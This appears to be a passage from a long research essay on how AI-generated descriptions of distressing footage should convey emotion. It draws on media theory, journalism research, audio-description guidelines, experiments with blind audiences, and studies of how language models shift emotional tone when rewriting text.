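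The French sociologist Luc Boltanski asked in *Distant Suffering* (1993) what viewers can decently do when they see suffering they cannot directly relieve. One option is to speak about it, and he distinguished several ways of doing so. People may denounce whoever caused the suffering, respond tenderly to the sufferer and anyone who helps, or contemplate the horror itself. A describer who decides to convey the emotion of the protest clip must therefore also choose where to direct it. An account that focuses on the officer invites indignation, while one that follows the people who help the woman up invites sympathy.

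In *The Spectatorship of Suffering* (2006), the media scholar Lilie Chouliaraki argued that television reports invite more concern for some sufferers than for others. Some reports give a few bare facts about distant deaths and show nobody as a person with a life, so viewers have little reason to care. Her argument is probably the best support for step 3 in the literature on distant suffering. AI descriptions could have the same fault. A model could write "a mother sobs" about a death in London and "casualties were reported" about one in Khartoum, and each sentence might pass as accurate on its own.

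### What plain detail can supply

The flat version of the protest clip leaves out the push, the two hands, the road, the screams, the man's shout and his breaking voice. All of these are observable, and including them needn't take more space. "Police officer pushes woman to the road at protest; onlookers scream" has eleven words, three fewer than the flat version. For this clip, the critics of step 3 are largely right, because plain detail restores most of the gravity.

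It doesn't quite restore everything. "Scream" can mean a single shriek or 20 seconds of shrieking, so the describer may need to say how long it lasted. The clip is mostly chanting, and the push comes suddenly. Describing the chants first and then the push preserves some of the shock without emotional adjectives.

Comparisons can help convey scale. Kauppinen discusses the philosopher David Bourget's example of people who know that the Sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth but grasp it only when they picture a basketball beside a small apple seed. Similarly, a description of a crush that killed 150 people could add that this is about five full school classes. The comparison may well move readers, and they can check the arithmetic.

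Footage of grief is harder to describe by actions alone because little happens in it. "A woman stands beside a coffin" is true but leaves out almost everything that matters. Suppose she is sobbing and keeps hold of the coffin when the bearers try to lift it. Saying so conveys more than "heartbroken" would, but the describer has to focus on her grief and use more words. A rule against mentioning emotion would make an accurate description of this clip impossible. There is therefore a strong case for conveying the emotion that people in the footage show, but a much weaker one for the describer's own evaluative wording.

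### Who decides which emotion fits?

The officer's brother may think anger at the officer is unfair, perhaps because the woman was blocking an ambulance before the recording began. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds Srinivasan persuasive but points out that we need an independent theory of morality to judge whether anger is apt. To convey fitting anger, a model would have to judge from 40 seconds of video that the push was wrong. Pål-Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, goes further and argues that whether an emotion fits depends on the cares and commitments of the person who has it. If so, no single tone could suit both the officer's brother and the woman's brother.

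D'Arms offers one answer in an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*. People who disagree about whether it is shameful to back down from a fight are giving competing answers to the same question, and a survey of what people feel would not settle it. His example is a gay teenager who still feels ashamed because of his family and society, but has concluded that he has nothing to be ashamed of. So disagreement doesn't show that every answer is equally good. But this is little help to a system that has to write a sentence for both brothers now.

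A more practical reply is that people disagree much more about some emotions than others. Anger fits only if somebody did wrong, so anyone who disputes the wrong will dispute the anger. Fear requires danger and grief requires loss, and these are often plain to everyone. Both brothers could agree that a woman lying in a road is in danger, and mourners at a funeral agree that someone has died. A system can convey danger and loss at full strength and leave the question of blame open. Flat wording also implies a judgment about how serious the push was, because a reader will take "contact" to mean that nothing much happened.

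### Propaganda and habit

Emotional accounts are useful to people who want a war. In October 1990 a weeping 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl told a group of US congressmen that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators and left them to die. Politicians repeated her story when arguing for war with Iraq. Journalists later revealed that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington and that a public relations firm had helped arrange her testimony. Human rights investigators found no reliable evidence for the killings. A summary that conveyed her distress perfectly would have helped spread the story.

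Sincere reporters can also do damage. During the Bosnian war, the editor Mick Hume accused Bell and others of turning suffering Bosnians into "cannon fodder" for their "personal crusades", although Prospect adds that Hume's own circle wanted pro-Serb rather than objective journalism. LSE's *Should journalists covering suffering allow their own emotions to become part of the story?* (2014) discusses a personal video about Gaza by the Channel 4 presenter Jon Snow. It expresses unease about journalists becoming "emotional cheerleaders" in such a divided conflict, even where the suffering was disproportionately on one side, and objects to people on social media praising reporting merely because it matched their opinions.

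Brock, then head of journalism at City University in London, accepted that Bell might be sparing and knowledgeable in his caring, but complained that others were not and that indignation had become "a routine commodity in news". This objection applies especially to AI. Bell had spent years in Bosnia before he called for force, but a model can easily express outrage about every clip it receives without knowing anything about the background.

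Supporters of attachment cite what the reporting from Bosnia achieved. Frei (2025), in *Steve Hewlett Memorial Lecture 2025 delivered by Matt Frei*, says that reports of camps and massacres pressured governments to act, and that the peace accords might never have happened without them. But he credits "crucial information", which Little's kind of reporting would also have provided.

A better reply is that propagandists use flat language as well. George Orwell complained in 1946 that governments bombed defenceless villages and called it "pacification". Banning emotional words would not stop that kind of propaganda. Anger at killings that never took place also isn't fitting, which is a reason to reject the incubator story. A describer therefore has to establish what happened before conveying how grave it was. If a model has only the girl's testimony, it can report that she wept and what she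 alleged, but it has no basis for writing as though the killings happened.

### The people nobody films

Sympathy tends to go to people who have been filmed. The Spectator (1995) argued that reporters like Bell become advocates for their own story as well as for a cause, while thousands of unfilmed victims in places such as Azerbaijan and Algeria get no coverage because reaching them costs too much. People also feel more for individuals than for groups. Kauppinen cites an experiment by Kogut and Ritov in which people were willing to give more to treat one named child than to treat a group of eight. Global Issues' *The Peace Journalism Option* adds that human-interest stories can crowd out analysis, and calls Bell's attachment "only half a solution". AI systems that draw emotion from video could make sympathy more uneven, because some wars produce thousands of clips and others almost none.

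This objection has little force when a user asks about one video, though, because describing the protest clip flatly would not help victims elsewhere. The objection matters a good deal for a system that chooses which events to cover. A morning news summary might give three vivid sentences to a filmed push and half a line to an unfilmed massacre. Its designers could instead base the amount of detail on how grave each event was, and use written testimony where there is no footage. A survivor's account can supply names and describe the particular acts that a camera would have recorded.

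## The case for attributing emotion and letting the user choose

A system can report that a man at a protest was angry without judging whether his anger was justified. With this approach, called attribution, the system reports emotion as a fact about someone in the footage and explains how it knows. Another proposal is to let each user choose how much emotion a description includes.

Attributing emotion and letting the user choose how much of it to include work well together, but they solve different problems. Attribution makes clear whose emotion a description conveys, whatever its length. A user who can only choose the amount could easily ask for an emotionally charged version in which the judgements are unattributed. Someone might also want one without the other. For example, a court might insist that a police report attribute every emotion, but not want prosecutors to choose how vivid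 the report is.

### Giving each emotion an owner

Readers of "People scream, and a witness calls it an attack" can wonder what the witness saw and whether he knows the victim, but readers of "An attack left people terrified" can't, because it doesn't mention a witness.

Reporters have long conveyed emotion by attributing it to other people. In *The strategic ritual of emotionality*, Wahl-Jorgensen (2013) studied articles that won Pulitzer Prizes between 1995 and 2011, taking the prize as a sign of what the profession admires. She used content analysis, checking each article for a fixed list of features. The list drew on research into news narratives and on appraisal theory, a branch of linguistics that studies how texts express feelings and judgements. She found that the stories relied heavily on emotion, but that reporters "outsourced" it by describing other people's feelings or getting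 sources to talk about them.

*The key to writing a Pulitzer Prize-winning story* (The Conversation, 2017), her own account of the research, reports that more than three in five stories opened with an anecdote and fewer than one in five with the conventional summary of the main facts. Individuals caught up in the news featured in 62.4% of the stories. The emotional language described people such as worried investors or frightened children, never the reporter. This was true of investigative and international reporting as well as features.

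The research shows that journalists can convey a lot of emotion without expressing their own, and that prize juries don't mind. It can't show that the emotion was why they won, because the sample contained only winners. It also didn't measure what readers felt or understood.

An AI model needs to show its evidence for people's emotions more often than these prize-winning reporters do, because it has interviewed nobody. Sposato (2021), in *Understanding the Strategic Ritual of Emotionality in Feature Journalism*, an undergraduate study, cites Wahl-Jorgensen's finding that only 6.2% of the feature stories relied on direct or indirect quotes. The writers mostly described people's feelings on their own authority, and readers trusted that they had done the interviews.

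### How a quotation or a detail can move people

Sposato's own sample was the Pulitzer-winning features from 1979 to 2020. One of them, Lisa Pollak's "The Umpire's Sons", is about a baseball umpire whose two sons had the same deadly disease. Pollak conveys his grief through the boys' specialist, who recalled that the umpire sobbed, held the doctor's hand and begged him to say it wasn't true. She doesn't tell readers how sad this is, and it probably affects them more because they work it out themselves.

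Physical detail works similarly. The Associated Press opened a series on forced labour in the seafood industry by describing Burmese men who stared through the rusty bars of a locked cage and lived on a few bites of rice and curry a day. The strongest word in the passage is "slaves", and the cage justifies it. A reader who doubts the word can check it against the facts beside it, but the charged version of the protest clip gives no such facts for "brutal".

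A writer can also use other people's reactions to show how bad something was without describing it in full. Sposato quotes a fellow prize-winner's praise for Eli Sanders' "The Bravest Woman in Seattle", about the trial of a man who attacked two women at home. Sanders described how the bailiff, the court reporter and the prosecutor reacted as the survivor testified, rather than detailing every act. An AI description of a killing could likewise mention that the person filming begins to sob. It would still have to state that somebody died, because people sob for other reasons.

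### When nobody speaks

Attributing an emotion requires a speaker or a visible sign, and some footage has neither. For example, a man who stands motionless in front of a collapsed house for a full minute may have lost his family, or he may be a surveyor. An honest describer can report only that he stood still in front of the collapsed house for a minute.

Saying who feels an emotion isn't enough by itself, because "the crowd is frightened" is still an inference, and faces don't reliably show what people feel. "People scream and run from the police line" describes what can be seen and heard instead. When a describer has to infer, a phrase such as "sounds distressed" at least marks the inference, though a description full of "seems" and "appears" soon becomes as flat as "bystanders react".

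A method that depends on speech also favours people who talk. The woman in the protest clip says nothing. An unconscious person can't be quoted, nor can someone whose language the transcription software doesn't handle, while a police spokesman can give a fluent statement by the evening. Describing what silent people do, such as how the woman holds her wrist after the fall, partly corrects this imbalance.

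Choosing whom to quote is a judgement too. *Journalism and Emotional Work* (Pantti and Wahl-Jorgensen, 2021) describes journalism's unwritten rules about who should discuss their feelings and which feelings suit the occasion. Reporters may, for example, focus on grief and compassion, which unite or calm an audience, and give less space to disruptive anger. A model that learned from their articles could pick up the same habit, quoting the mourners at a funeral but leaving out the cousin shouting at the police.

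If a second bystander in the protest clip had shouted, "She went for him!", a summary that quoted only one of the two would be accurate but badly misleading. Sposato argues that borrowing emotion from sources damages objectivity unless the writer accounts for all perspectives. No one-line summary can do that, but when speakers contradict each other about the facts, a system could quote both or neither and say how many people said what. If only one man shouted, "one man shouts" is more accurate than "witnesses say". The verb matters too, because "claims" suggests that he is wrong and "points out" suggests that he is right.

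### Letting users set the amount

One reason to let users choose is that they want different things from the same description. For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 blind or low-vision users of Be My AI, an app that describes photographs, and examined 50 of its descriptions. The descriptions usually ended with a remark about mood, such as a "serene and peaceful atmosphere" or a dog's apparent happiness. Several participants found such remarks useful for understanding animals and social situations. One said she might not want the app to "editorialize" and might want only the facts. Another liked having the interpretation but wanted to be able to change it.

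In *ViDscribe*, Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in video descriptions. Eight blind people used the ViDscribe website over a week to watch YouTube videos of their choice, with descriptions by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They could adjust the length, frequency and focus of the descriptions, leave out colours, type their own instructions, and choose "objective" or "subjective" narration. For objective narration, the model was instructed not to infer emotion unless it was clearly visible. For subjective narration, it was instructed to describe mood, atmosphere and whatever feelings reasonably fitted the visual cues.

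Participants customised the descriptions for 51 of their 81 videos. They rated their enjoyment at an average of 3.97 out of 5 with customised descriptions and 3.45 with standard ones, although the study was too small for significance tests. They chose subjective narration for only 14 of the 51 videos, eight of which were film, animation or entertainment. One participant found it "too subjective" for a trailer for the film *Kill Bill*. Over the week, participants moved towards shorter descriptions, and some complained of "AI fluff", but their use of subjective narration showed no clear trend.

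The ViDscribe switch adds mood only by adding interpretation, so it has no setting for someone who wants the full force of the protest clip without the model's guesses about what people feel. A better control would add observed and attributed detail. At a low setting the description would mention the screams, and at a higher one it would add how long they lasted and that the man's voice broke. It should also add detail about everyone involved, including anything the officer shouted before the push, because letting users choose whose feelings to hear about would turn the control into a way of flattering them.

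Smaller pieces of evidence also support letting users choose. Fifteen blind or low-vision people interviewed for *Audio Description Customization* (2024) wanted to control tone and other properties. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), seven participants compared human and AI descriptions of the same videos, and their preferences varied by person and genre. *Understanding Visual Arts Experiences of Blind People* (2023) proposes letting gallery visitors switch between objective descriptions and subjective opinions. Offering subjective descriptions is easier in a gallery than on a news site, though, where they could contribute to someone's imprisonment.

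### The effort of choosing

Controlling how an AI describes images takes work for the user. In *Say It My Way* (2026), Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues taught 11 blind people several ways to steer Be My AI, such as asking for less detail or explaining their goal, and then had them use it at home for ten days. Across 418 exchanges, participants most often just asked a question. One said she forgot about the techniques when she was trying to get information. Participants customised less when they were in a hurry, in 46% of exchanges compared with 54% otherwise. *Customization is Key* (2024), a study of charts with 13 blind or low-vision users, found that customisation made information easier to find and remember but added complexity, so it was most helpful to people who already knew similar tools.

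A system could spare people this work by using context to guess what they want. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024), in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, built a browser extension that uses a web page's text to help describe its images. Twelve blind users of AI description tools compared the results with descriptions based on the image alone. They preferred the context-aware version 76% of the time for images the researchers had picked, and for 16 of the 24 images they picked themselves. They liked getting people's names and details relevant to the page, such as the upholstery of a sofa for sale. But the context-aware descriptions left out some emotion. For a news photograph of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, two participants preferred the ordinary description, which mentioned the couple's "serious expressions" when the context-aware one did not.

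More seriously, these descriptions take on the tone and vocabulary of the page. This suits a car blog, but an activist's page and a police union's page could produce different descriptions of the same frame of the protest clip. The researchers checked descriptions of 24 images and found that context did not increase subjective statements overall. Still, one description of a singer holding her awards said the awards' gleam symbolised a "brand transformation", an idea that came from the accompanying post.

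Participants also found the context-aware descriptions more plausible, rating them 3.75 out of 5 against 3.27, and one said he trusted them more because the details matched the page. It would be a mistake to trust a description of a disputed photograph for that reason. If the page calls the push an "attack" and the description repeats the word, a blind reader may think the picture confirms the article. The page is a good source for names and for what the reader is likely to care about, but the description should attribute the page's judgements to its author.

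### A plain account first, with more on request

Layered descriptions make choosing easier. The user gets a short, plain account and can ask for more. *ADx3* (2026) describes a system that lets film viewers press a key and ask, for example, what a character looks like.

Cheema, Seifi and Fazli (2025), in *Describe Now*, tested something similar with 20 blind or low-vision people and seven short videos. Participants could press one key to pause the video and hear a description of up to 25 words, or another to hear up to 100 words. They enjoyed deciding what to hear and when. Some also hoped to avoid censorship by human describers, who one participant thought were often too careful when describing people. But choosing when to hear descriptions was tiring and interrupted the video, and some feared missing things they hadn't known to ask about. Six preferred ready-made descriptions for entertainment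 because they wanted to stay immersed.

None of these studies focused on real violence or grief, but layering seems well suited to both. The brief description should come first because listeners can't unhear details they didn't want. For a shooting, it might be "A gunman shoots a man dead at close range; the footage shows the wound." A human rights investigator could then ask about the wound, while someone looking for news of a missing brother could ask only about the victim's clothes.

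The first layer has to make clear how grave the event is, or users will have no reason to open the next one. It may be all that most people hear. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel offered a longer description on request, and participants rarely opened it. Participants in *Describe Now* did use the longer version, an average of 3.6 times per video compared with 5.4 for the shorter one, perhaps because both took a single key press. So if only the second layer mentions the screams, many users will never learn of them.

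### Who sets the default?

Every adjustable system has a default, and people tend to keep it. In a 2001 study, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that far more employees of a large American company joined its pension plan once enrolment was automatic, and that many kept the contribution rate and fund the company had chosen. Most people probably care less about tone than about their pensions, so they have even less reason to look for the setting that changes it.

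The ViDscribe study is the closest evidence on descriptions, and its results are mixed. Participants changed something for 63% of their videos, which is a high share, but they were volunteers paid to try a tool whose main feature was customisation. Narration was objective by default, and 67 of the 81 videos stayed that way. Some participants no doubt preferred objective narration, and others may never have thought about it. The study can't separate the two groups because nobody started on the subjective setting.

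User control doesn't settle whether descriptions should be neutral or emotional, since whoever picks the default picks the tone for most users. Asking people once and saving the answer would help, and participants in Cheema and colleagues' ViDscribe study wanted to save their settings. But a person who chooses atmospheric narration for films may not want it for footage of a massacre, so a system would need separate settings for news and entertainment. For news, attributed description is a sensible default because it includes the screams, which a user might not know to ask about, and leaves out judgments such as "brutal", which a user can easily request.

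Descriptions also reach people who never chose the setting. An activist can turn the detail up, copy the result and post it, and the people who read it won't know that a calmer version exists. A label naming the setting would help while it stayed attached. Keeping the central facts the same at every setting is safer, so that even the shortest and calmest version says that the officer pushed her.

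## What blind audiences gain and lose from neutral description

The case for neutral description depends on people being able to supply the feeling themselves once they have the facts. This is harder for blind people, who often can't check a description against the picture.

Audio describers, who describe films, plays and television aloud for blind and partially sighted people, have argued about neutral description for decades. Researchers have tested neutral descriptions against emotional ones with blind audiences, but almost always using fiction.

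### The traditional rule

The American Council of the Blind's *Audio Description Standards* (2009) gives the traditional rule as "what you see is what you say". Describers should say "He's clenching his fist" instead of "He is furious", and "She is crying" instead of "She is upset", so that listeners can form their own interpretations. Britain's television regulator at the time, the Independent Television Commission (ITC), also told describers to describe what was there and not give a personal version of it.

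The two American examples differ in how much they leave out. Crying is good evidence that someone is upset, so "She is crying" loses very little. But a man might clench his fist in anger, pain or triumph. A sighted viewer would normally know which from his face and from what had just happened, while a listener who hears only about the fist has just that one clue. The describer could add the others, but often has only a few seconds between lines of dialogue. "He is furious" takes less time and may convey the scene more accurately.

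The Council didn't want flat descriptions either. It recommended vivid verbs such as "stumble" and "saunter" over "walk", told describers not to censor violence, and asked them to check that they had conveyed the scene's emotion correctly. It acknowledged that its source documents were based mostly on experience rather than scientific research.

The British regulator's guidance (ITC, 2000) relied mostly on studies by Audetel, a European consortium that played described programmes to 200 blind and partially sighted people and ran a trial service on British television in 1994. Most of the people interviewed wanted as much detail as possible, but some older viewers lost concentration during long descriptions, and viewers aged 15 to 20 wanted short, precise ones. These preferences concern length more than tone, but they show that no single style will suit everyone.

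Describers disagree about emotion. *The Accessible Museum* (Hutchinson and Eardley, 2020) reports on a questionnaire answered by 42 museum description practitioners in 12 countries. When asked whether a description should create an emotional experience of an artwork, Europeans gave a median answer of 4 out of 5 and Americans 3, but one British describer objected that creating this experience was the artwork's job.

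### Britain drops "impersonal"

Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, used to recommend that audio description be "unobtrusive and impersonal". It proposed dropping that advice in July 2023 and confirmed the change in April 2024 in *Ensuring the quality of TV and on-demand services* (2024). Most organisations that responded to the proposal supported a style that varied with the programme and its audience. In interviews commissioned by Ofcom, disabled viewers generally preferred detailed descriptions, including of body language and emotions, but didn't want a tone so expressive that it distracted from the programme.

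The final version of Ofcom's *Guidelines on Providing TV and On Demand Access Services* permits both neutral and subjective styles. It also allows a describer to make a judgement when the meaning or humour depends on it, such as calling a shirt ugly when the joke is about the shirt. Like the American Council of the Blind, Ofcom tells describers not to censor violence unnecessarily. The guidelines are recommendations, so a broadcaster can keep its old style.

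Calling the shirt "ugly" is a poor precedent for calling a police officer "brutal". The programme's makers intended viewers to find the shirt ugly, and a listener who doesn't know that will miss the joke. The protest clip has no author whose meaning depends on viewers seeing the officer as brutal.

Ofcom gives stronger advice on conveying emotion to deaf audiences than to blind ones. It says subtitlers should describe tone of speech, and sign-language interpreters should "emotionally reflect the content" by portraying the speaker's intonation. A deaf viewer of the protest clip should therefore learn that the man's voice is breaking. For blind viewers of news, Ofcom mainly recommends reading on-screen text aloud and dubbing foreign speech. The BBC replied that it sometimes has to keep the original voice for editorial reasons, and then tries to convey the main message elsewhere in the programme.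 A blind viewer might then hear a mother's grief in a language they don't know, and only later learn what she said.

Ofcom thinks that news bulletins with a lot of speech may gain little from audio description, and the ITC thought much the same in 2000. That is reasonable when a reporter explains the pictures, but much less so for 40 seconds of phone footage with no narrator, which a blind person might well ask an AI model to describe.

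### Do emotional words make listeners feel more?

*Testing audio narration* (Ramos Caro, 2016), a Spanish study, comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. It used neutral and emotive descriptions of film scenes that evoke fear, sadness or disgust. For example, "Bambi bows his head" in the neutral version became "Bambi was shattered" in the emotive one. The emotive versions also included metaphors, guesses about motives, the describer's opinions and loaded verbs, such as "spy" instead of "observe". The same actress read both versions in a neutral voice.

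Twenty blind people and 20 blindfolded sighted people each heard six scenes with neutral descriptions and six with emotive ones. They wore heart monitors and rated their feelings, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. Blind listeners felt more upset during sad scenes when the description was emotive, rating this feeling 3.75 rather than 3.15, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). Their anxiety during frightening scenes rose from 2.68 to 3.18. Ramos Caro counted this as significant at p = 0.09, although the usual threshold is 0.05. Disgust barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.28.

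This is fairly weak evidence. Ramos Caro compared the two versions on 34 measures for the blind group, so one or two p-values would probably fall below 0.05 by chance, and only one did. The emotive version scored higher on 28 of the 34, which suggests a small real effect. But the measures overlap, since a person who feels scared will usually report feeling frightened too, so the 28 results aren't independent evidence.

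The blind listeners also said whether each description had helped them imagine the characters' feelings. They said yes in 110 of 120 answers about the neutral versions and 119 of 120 about the emotive ones. Five of the ten "no" answers about the neutral versions were for frightening scenes. So the neutral descriptions nearly always gave listeners some idea of what characters felt, although nobody checked whether that idea was correct.

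Ramos Caro suggests that the disgust scenes were so visual that having any description mattered more to listeners than its style. Their disgust was also already above 4 out of 5, so it had little room to rise. If the same is true of real injuries, a plain account of a wound may affect listeners almost as much as one that calls it horrifying.

The experiment can't show which kind of emotive wording had an effect. The emotive scripts included both reports of emotions that characters show, such as "Bambi was shattered", and the describer's own judgments, such as "a disgusting rat". An AI system could easily include the first kind and leave out the second. Some listeners liked words such as "disgusting", but others disliked the metaphor "the blood froze in her veins", and one thought it irrelevant to say that a character was very sad.

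In *Film language, film emotions and the experience of blind and partially sighted viewers*, Bardini (2020) tested three descriptions of *Nuit Blanche*, a short film without dialogue. Two strangers look at each other across a street and walk towards each other in slow motion. The woman breaks through a restaurant window and a car hits the man, but they keep walking until they are about to kiss. All three descriptions were based on one professional describer's draft and were similar in length. In the conventional version, the strangers' "lips come closer", whereas in the two interpretive versions they are about to kiss and they walk "decidedly".

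Forty-five blind and partially sighted people in Catalonia took part, with 15 hearing each version. Those who heard an interpretive version reported more joy at the climax and better access to the film's emotional aspects. Style had no significant effect on interest, on how well people thought they could follow the story, or on their rating of the film as an emotional experience. Organisations for blind people formed the groups according to who was available, so the groups may have differed from the start.

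The extra joy may not have come from emotional language. A listener who has just heard about broken glass and a car crash may be unsure whether the scene is happy, and "about to kiss" makes clear that it is. The phrase is an interpretation, but hardly a sentimental one. A describer of the protest clip could help in the same way by saying that the man shouts at the officer, if the footage shows it, since "a man shouts" doesn't specify whom he is shouting at.

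In *Creative description*, Walczak and Fryer (2017) compared standard and creative descriptions of two extracts from a naturalistic drama. The creative version gave blind and visually impaired people a stronger sense of being present in the scene, and seemed especially natural to those who had lost their sight recently. But it also described camera work, so these effects can't be attributed to emotional wording alone.

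### The *Benjamin Button* experiment

Researchers have since taken the question beyond Europe, including El-Taweel, El-Taweel and colleagues (2025), in *Standard vs. Creative Audio Description in Arabic*, and Cao, Eriss and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral and emotive styles of audio description*. An experiment in the Chinese city of Lanzhou, also from 2025, found a clear advantage for emotive description. Fifty visually impaired people listened to two clips from the romantic film *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*, each lasting 12 or 13 minutes. Each person heard one clip with a neutral description and the other with an emotive one, and the researchers varied which clip had which style. A single synthetic voice read both. These were the average ratings out of 5:

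| Measure | Neutral | Emotive |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 3.96 | 4.34 |
| Confusion | 2.20 | 1.44 |
| Sense of physical space | 3.17 | 3.99 |
| Engagement | 3.38 | 3.97 |
| Seeming natural and believable | 3.21 | 4.06 |

All five differences were statistically significant, and 40 of the 50 people preferred the emotive style. The effects were small to moderate, with sizes from about 0.3 to 0.6. The researchers called them large, but they appear to have read the wrong column of their statistical output.

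The lower confusion score, apparently the best evidence that neutral wording harms understanding, may reflect differences other than tone. The neutral script was a translation of a British one, while the emotive script was written in China, and they differed in much more than tone. In one scene of the British script, Benjamin sits by a fire and falls asleep. The Chinese script adds that he is waiting for Elizabeth and that she never comes. Listeners may well have found the Chinese version clearer because it explained what was going on, and a neutral description could also have mentioned that Elizabeth doesn't appear.

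The Chinese script also left things out. In a sailing scene, the British version mentions a rocket rising above the clouds and the lovers diving from the boat by moonlight. The Chinese version replaces these details with remarks about their passion and bliss. Blind listeners can't mark a description down for omitting details they don't know about, but some complained that the emotional language made it harder to tell what was happening or where. The higher score for physical space therefore reflects how strongly listeners felt they were in a place, and they may have known less about it.

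Familiarity could have helped the emotive script too, since Chinese describers often interpret and comment on what they see. The researchers used one film and one pair of scripts, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

The benefit of the emotive style also depended on whether people's visual impairment was acquired or congenital. Those with acquired impairments rated their engagement at 3.01 with the neutral description and 4.12 with the emotive one. Those with congenital conditions gave almost equal scores of 3.78 and 3.82. Walczak and Fryer's finding about recent sight loss is consistent with this. People who remember seeing films may be more aware of what a neutral description leaves out. They are also the majority of the audience, as the American Council of the Blind estimated that only 1% to 2% of legally blind people were blind from birth.

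### More feeling or the right feeling?

These experiments mostly measured whether emotive wording made people feel more. To judge affective fidelity, researchers would need to know whether blind listeners felt roughly what sighted viewers felt. Neither Bardini nor the researchers in Lanzhou included a sighted group, and the sighted people in Ramos Caro's experiment wore blindfolds. When her blind listeners became more upset, their reaction may have moved closer to a sighted viewer's or gone beyond it.

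In 2012 Louise Fryer and Jonathan Freeman reported that people with impaired sight felt more present in described film scenes than sighted people did in the same scenes without description. Listeners may enjoy that in a film, but a description of a police officer pushing someone could make the push feel more intense than it would to a sighted viewer.

### From films to news

No published experiments appear to have tested neutral against emotive descriptions of news footage with blind audiences. Results from fiction may not apply to news, because film-makers usually intend a particular feeling. A describer who makes the kiss in *Nuit Blanche* sound joyful is probably following the director. A protest has no director, and viewers may disagree about what they ought to feel. Mistakes also matter more in news. Saying that Elizabeth adores Benjamin when she is bored would spoil a scene, but a real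 person's job or trial could be affected if a description says an officer looked furious when he looked frightened.

Audiences also want different things from news than from films. The Lanzhou questionnaire included losing track of time as a sign of engagement, which is a reasonable aim for a romantic film. Someone trying to work out who was at fault at a protest would probably prefer to stay alert. A fair test with news would compare what listeners and sighted viewers believed had happened and how serious they thought it was.

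Blind audiences might lose more from neutral wording in news than in fiction. Films have music and dialogue that guide the listener's feelings, while phone footage may have only confused noise. The people in the footage are also real, so missing their distress matters more than missing a fictional character's.

How much a blind audience loses from neutral description depends largely on whether they can hear the original sound. Audio description accompanies a soundtrack, and Ofcom advises describers not to repeat what listeners can already hear. A blind person playing the protest clip hears the screams and the man's breaking voice, so "A police officer pushes a woman with both hands and she falls onto the road" would supply most of what is missing. In a written summary, or with a silent security recording, the same sentence leaves out the crowd's distress. AI developers who borrow the rules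 of audio description for written summaries would therefore need to describe the important sounds as well.

The voice that reads a description also matters. Some of Ramos Caro's blind listeners complained that the actress sounded too neutral for sad scenes. The American Council of the Blind prefers human narrators, and guidelines put to its members in June 2025 refer to their "emotional nuance". Blind people often use screen readers, which speak text aloud in a synthetic voice and may read "a man sobs" in the same tone as any other text. The wording then has to convey more of the emotion, so plain details, such as how long he sobs, matter more.

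## What AI summaries now do to emotional tone, and why

Some researchers have found that AI models reduce the emotion in texts they rewrite, while others have found that they increase it. Both findings can be correct because the researchers used different kinds of writing, gave the models different tasks and measured emotion in different ways. They all studied text, so their results apply only indirectly to footage.

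### Tweets come out calmer

For a paper published in PNAS Nexus in February 2025, Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal had AI models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change, then scored the sentiment of both versions. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both moved towards neutral with every model tested, even when the researchers prompted the models to preserve the original sentiment. Amazon product reviews lost emotion in the same way.

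The losses were large enough that when the team repeated earlier studies of public feeling about climate change using the rephrased tweets, the results were notably different.

DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the work used GPT-4 as the model and VADER as the scoring tool. VADER adds up ratings for individual words and adjusts the total for signs of intensity, including capital letters and exclamation marks. Tweets are full of these, and a model that rephrases a tweet will often remove them. "This is a DISASTER!!!" therefore scores as less negative once it becomes "This is a disaster." Readers would also find the second version calmer, so the flattening is real. But a news article has few all-caps words and exclamation marks to remove.

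Xu, Zhu and colleagues gave climate posts from Twitter and Reddit to four models (Gemma, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude) and asked them to continue each post or reply to it. The models wrote with less intensity than people did, and they often shifted negative emotion towards neutral or even positive. The replies are weak evidence about summaries, since a calm reply to a furious post may just be polite. The continuations are stronger evidence, because the model should keep the original author's voice.

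### News comes out more emotional

In *LLMs Enhance Emotional Expression While Maintaining Analytical Depth in News Writing*, Mazzone, Harlan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with local news. They had 11 models rewrite 3,623 Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service articles from 2011 to 2023, along with their headlines. The rewrites contained more emotional expression, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.33 for headlines and 0.83 for articles.

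Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average rewritten article was more emotional than about 80% of the original articles, and the average rewritten headline more emotional than about 63% of the original headlines. The added emotion did not seem to reduce analytical thinking, and some models' versions scored higher on it.

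Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro (2026), in *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content*, compared Portuguese news articles by people and by three models. They used LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as anger or sadness. These were the models' differences from human writers in factual news:

| Type of word | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
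| All emotion | +96% | +100% | +111% |
| Positive emotion | +114% | +119% | +133% |
| Anger | −15% | −23% | −19%* |
| Sadness | −31% | −23%* | −39% |
| Hearing | −50% | −35% | −19% |

*Not statistically significant.

The models used about twice as many emotional words as the human writers but fewer words for anger and sadness. An AI article about a funeral could therefore use more emotional words than a reporter's while expressing less grief. The models also used fewer words about hearing, which suggests they may leave out screams when describing a recording, although these articles did not describe recordings.

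Rodrigues and colleagues think that safety training probably steers models away from upsetting material, which is plausible, but a word count can't confirm it. They gave the models a short prompt with the story, its purpose and its evidence, but not the human article. Their results therefore show how models write news without a source article, but not how they change one when they summarize it.

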